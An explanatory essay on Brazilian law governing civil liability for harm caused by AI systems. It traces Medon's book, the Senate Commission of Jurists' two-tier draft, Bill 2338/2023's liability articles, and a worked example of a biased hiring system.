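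In the 2020 book, Medon rejects legal personality for robots, at least for now. Salles and Costa report that he thinks Brazilian law should classify robots as things, because they fit neither article 2 of the Civil Code, on human beings, nor articles 41 to 44, on legal persons such as companies and associations. He also asks who would manage a robot's assets, how anyone could punish it, and whether personality is the only or the least burdensome way to secure compensation. Rosenvald quotes a passage in which Medon, apparently borrowing another writer's words, adds that AI's autonomy is far from the ethical conduct on which being a person rests.

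The classification of AI as a thing describes present law, which Congress could change. Supporters of legal personality have a harder time showing that it is the least burdensome method, since insurance and funds can provide the same money without creating a new kind of person. The ethical objection is less decisive, because companies are also legal persons and Brazilian law does not require them to have a conscience.

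Europe did not adopt the idea of legal personality for AI. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself proposed that any reform should begin by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Rosenvald reports that by May 2022 Parliament wanted strict liability with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, and fault-based liability with presumed fault for the rest. The Commission's draft directive on AI liability, published in September 2022, did not require insurance, and the Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

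## How have scholars and lawmakers used or disputed the book's ideas?

Salles and Costa cite the book on insurance and legal personality, and Rosenvald cites it on legal personality. Both articles are about insurance, and neither reviews the book.

Medon's doubt that a single regime can fit all AI also came up at a Senate hearing in May 2022, where Rosenvald said that nobody can settle liability for AI in advance. As Medon had put it "em outra situação" ("on another occasion"), Rosenvald said, everything depends on the type of system and how autonomous it really is. He gave smart contracts, robotic surgery and driverless cars as examples. Rosenvald credited Medon without naming the 2020 book, and Medon had written about AI liability elsewhere, so this isn't a citation of the book.

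Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, cites Medon's article with Teffé, not his book, when she asks whether Brazil's AI bill offers effective solutions for harm caused by autonomous systems. She concludes that the bill does not, because it mostly refers judges to the existing codes. This conflicts with Medon's main claim, although she is criticizing the legislators, not him.

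### The dispute over Bill 21/2020

The Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020, a short bill of principles for AI, in September 2021. Under article 6, rules on the liability of AI developers and operators were to follow the fault-based model unless a statute provided otherwise. The bill kept strict liability for consumer claims and for the state. The fault-based default therefore mattered most to people who were neither consumers nor victims of a public body, such as job applicants.

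On 27 October 2021, a group of jurists published an open letter against the default. An article opposing their position appeared on 22 February 2022, five days after the Senate created the Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for this bill and two others. Medon was one of the Commission's 18 members, according to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022).

Medon and Danilo Doneda, a leading scholar of data protection, moderated the Commission's hearing on liability on 13 May 2022. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Medon's remarks. He warned against easy answers and said that the main aim should be to compensate victims in full, while leaving room for scientific and economic development. He also asked whether Brazil needed to legislate on AI liability. He said there are "muitas inteligências artificiais" ("many artificial intelligences"),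 with different risks that call for different legal solutions. These remarks are consistent with the book and are the clearest evidence that he brought its ideas into the legislative debate himself.

All four guests opposed the fault-based default. Anderson Schreiber thought it pointless for an ordinary statute to announce a preference, because a later statute would have to spell it out, making the first provision unnecessary. If Brazilian law had any preference, he said, it was for strict liability. He also objected to a single liability regime for all uses of AI, which he compared to a single regime for all medical techniques. He saw AI as an instrument and thought liability should depend on the activity it serves, so he saw no gap in the existing rules.

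At the hearing, Schreiber read article 927 more broadly than he had in his earlier writing. He had previously limited its clause on risky activities to those with a high degree of risk, such as those involving explosives. At the hearing he spoke of any risk above the ordinary and said that AI would "without any doubt" come under strict liability. The difference matters because the argument that existing law is enough depends heavily on how widely judges read that clause.

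Mulholland focused on how hard it would be for the victim of an opaque system to prove fault. She preferred to rely on article 927, with fault-based liability as an exception, and recommended compulsory insurance.

Rosenvald argued that the term "fault-based liability" was unclear, since it could mean proven fault, presumed fault or the breach of a legal duty. He also pointed out that strict liability can have several grounds. A court might compare the machine to an employee, a child, an animal or an inanimate thing. He considered discrimination by an AI system an inherent risk that justifies strict liability, even though nobody would call the activity dangerous.

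Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, of UERJ and the law firm BMA, distinguished the companies behind a system from its users. If forced to pick one regime for manufacturers and technology suppliers, she would choose strict liability. She thought a single regime impossible for users. In her view, a doctor who follows an app's recommendation has still made the decision and can't blame the app. The position of a driverless car's owner may depend on how autonomous the car is, whether the owner skipped a software update, and whether the car hit a pedestrian or another driverless car. Medon relies on very similar distinctions, but she did not attribute them to him. She credited a related distinction, between systems that replace human conduct and systems that only recommend, to Carlos Affonso Souza, who wrote the book's afterword.

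Guedes said that twenty liability specialists would have told the Commission the same thing as the four panelists. That may be true, but the panel's agreement is weak evidence for it, because Schreiber had supervised Medon's dissertation, Mulholland had examined it, and Guedes taught at the same university. Their agreement shows that the book's approach was common in one influential school of civil law, the one that trained Medon.

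### The Commission's two-tier rule

At the May hearing, Doneda said the Commission still needed to study whether to connect liability to risk regulation. By December it had decided to connect them. Under its draft, a supplier or operator that causes harm must compensate for it in full, however autonomous the system is. The supplier is whoever develops the system to put it on the market or use it in a service, and the operator is whoever uses it, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

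Under the rule, the supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system is strictly liable "na medida da participação de cada um no dano" ("to the extent of each one's participation in the harm"), as the Senado Federal report puts it. For other systems, "a culpa do agente causador do dano será presumida" ("the fault of the agent that caused the harm will be presumed"). Consumer claims stay under the Consumer Protection Code.

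The high-risk list included both of the book's main subjects. Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission's rapporteur, named credit assessment and autonomous vehicles that pose a risk to people as entries, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Excessive-risk systems, such as universal social scoring by the state, would be banned.

The similar wording is weak evidence that Medon's book influenced this rule. Medon sat on the Commission and had titled a section of his book "towards a dual system", and Mulholland calls the Commission's model "dualista". But the European Parliament had proposed much the same division in October 2020, and Rosenvald mentioned the Parliament's presumed-fault rule at the hearing. The Commission also presented the draft as the collective work of its members. It had divided the drafting among five subgroups, none of them devoted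 to liability, and Medon did not coordinate any of them.

The Commission's draft differs from the book on an important point. Medon thinks the right liability regime depends on the type of system and its autonomy. Under the draft, the choice between strict liability and presumed fault depends only on the risk category, and a system's autonomy never excuses anyone from paying damages.

### The text that replaced it

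Senate President Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the Commission's draft as Bill 2338/2023. Senators rewrote the liability chapter before passing the bill in December 2024. Mulholland reproduces the new articles, which leave consumer claims under the Consumer Protection Code (article 35) and other claims under the Civil Code and special legislation (article 36). If no statute determines which liability regime applies, the judge must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk, and the nature of the parties.

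Under Article 37, the judge "inverterá" ("shall reverse") the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The verb makes the reversal compulsory once the judge finds either condition.

| Issue | Commission's draft | Text passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer claims | Consumer Protection Code | Consumer Protection Code |
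| Other claims, high-risk system | Strict liability | Civil Code or special law; judge weighs autonomy, risk and the parties |
| Other claims, lower-risk system | Presumed fault | Same as for high-risk systems |
| Help with proof | Reversed burden in the presumed-fault tier | Reversed burden for any element of liability, if a condition is met |
| Several defendants | Each according to its participation | General rules of the codes |

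The Senate's text is in some ways closer to the book than the Commission's draft was. It leaves liability under the existing codes, which is Medon's main recommendation, and makes autonomy a factor in choosing the liability regime. These similarities do not show that any senator read him.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks job applications. The system has learned from the retailer's old hiring records to give low scores to people with employment gaps, many of whom are mothers. A woman who spent two years at home with a baby is rejected before anyone reads her application. She sues the retailer and the software company.

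Under the Commission's draft, the software company is the supplier and the retailer is the operator. The draft listed recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk, so both companies are strictly liable, even if they tested the system carefully. The candidate must still prove that she suffered harm and that the system caused it. If recruitment had not been on the list, the companies could have avoided liability by proving that they had taken proper care, perhaps by regularly auditing the system for bias.

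Under the draft, a victim may not be fully compensated when one defendant cannot pay. If the court puts her loss at R$40,000 and the software company's share at 75%, then on a literal reading the retailer owes her only R$10,000. If the software company is bankrupt, she loses the other R$30,000, even though the draft provides for full repair. Article 942 of the Civil Code is better for her because it makes everyone who jointly caused a harm liable for the whole sum.

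The retailer has sold her nothing, so under the Senate's text her claim against it falls under article 36. If the judge decided that automated hiring is a risky activity within article 927, the retailer would be strictly liable, as under the draft. Otherwise, the judge would apply the fault-based rule. But she would struggle to find out how the system calculated her score, so she has a strong case for reversing the burden of proof under article 37. The retailer would then have to prove that it was careful, or that the gap in her employment was not the reason she didn't get the job.

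She would therefore be less certain about whether fault matters, but would have more explicit help in proving causation. The draft passage that Mulholland quotes reverses the burden of proof only in the presumed-fault tier, so it would not have helped this applicant. Existing law reduces the difference somewhat, because the General Data Protection Law already allows a judge to reverse the burden for someone harmed by the improper handling of personal data.

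### Are the existing codes enough?

Mulholland regards the Senate's text as a step backwards that merely "states the obvious". Her most persuasive objection is that the text leaves too much to individual judges. Two applicants rejected by the same software could face different rules in different courts, and neither they nor the companies would know in advance which rules applied.

She also thinks the draft would have prevented more harm, because a company that knows it will be strictly liable for a high-risk system has a reason to assess the risks and document its decisions before using it. This is plausible, but the argument is stronger for the presumed-fault tier, where a company could win the case with good records. Under strict liability it can't, so it gains from precautions only if they reduce the number of accidents or their cost. The Senate's text keeps the classification of systems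 by risk and refers to it in article 36, but removes the automatic link between a high-risk classification and strict liability.

Causation is a harder problem. Suppose 100 women apply to the retailer. A fair system would have given 20 of them an interview, but the biased one interviews only 10. Of the 90 women it rejects, 10 lose an interview because of the bias and 80 would have been rejected anyway. If nobody can tell which 10, each woman has only a one-in-nine chance of being one of them, and under the ordinary rules all 90 may lose their claims.

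Mulholland would presume causation once the victim proved the harm and showed that the defendant's activity created a risk of which that harm is typical. This would help the 10 women who would have had an interview, but companies that could not rebut the presumption would also have to compensate the other 80. Article 37 has the same problem, because reversing the burden of proof does not establish who would have had an interview. A statute could instead give each woman a ninth of the value of an interview. Mulholland is right that the bill does not choose among these solutions.

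Mulholland cites a São Paulo case in which a voice actor said that an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software had used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the appeal court set that decision aside and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. She thinks the case confirms that judges are having to invent rules the legislature should have supplied. But it also gives some support to the other side, because the court used general duties of care to reject a bad defence without waiting for an AI statute.

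Mulholland also quotes Tepedino and Silva, who argue more generally for interpreting the existing codes except where new legislation is indispensable. Schreiber's point about activities adds a practical reason to rely on the codes. Courts already know how to treat a doctor, a shop or a transport company, and each can use the same AI model for a different purpose.

Mulholland was closer to this position in 2022, when she told the Commission that using Brazil's existing liability rules was the most suitable course. That statement is compatible with her later criticism if she expected judges to apply strict liability as a general rule, which article 36 does not guarantee. Still, her criticism goes well beyond the choice between fault and risk, as she also asks for rules on causation and on sharing liability among several companies.

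Two of her other arguments are less convincing. She suggests that the change served economic interests opposed to stricter liability, but she infers this from the content of the rule. She also contrasts Brazil with the European Union, whose AI Act classifies systems by risk, but that Act regulates how companies build and use AI and does not impose strict liability for systems it classifies as high-risk.

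Even so, she would keep article 37 of the chapter and article 38, which maintains liability for harm during supervised testing, so that experiments don't become a "zone of irresponsibility".

### The bill in December 2026

The Chamber of Deputies has not yet settled the matter. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing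 the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached.

On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to begin on 23 December (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The 2027 budget is a main priority. No vote on the AI bill had been reported by early December, so articles 35 to 37 are not yet law. If the deputies amend them, the bill must go back to the Senate.
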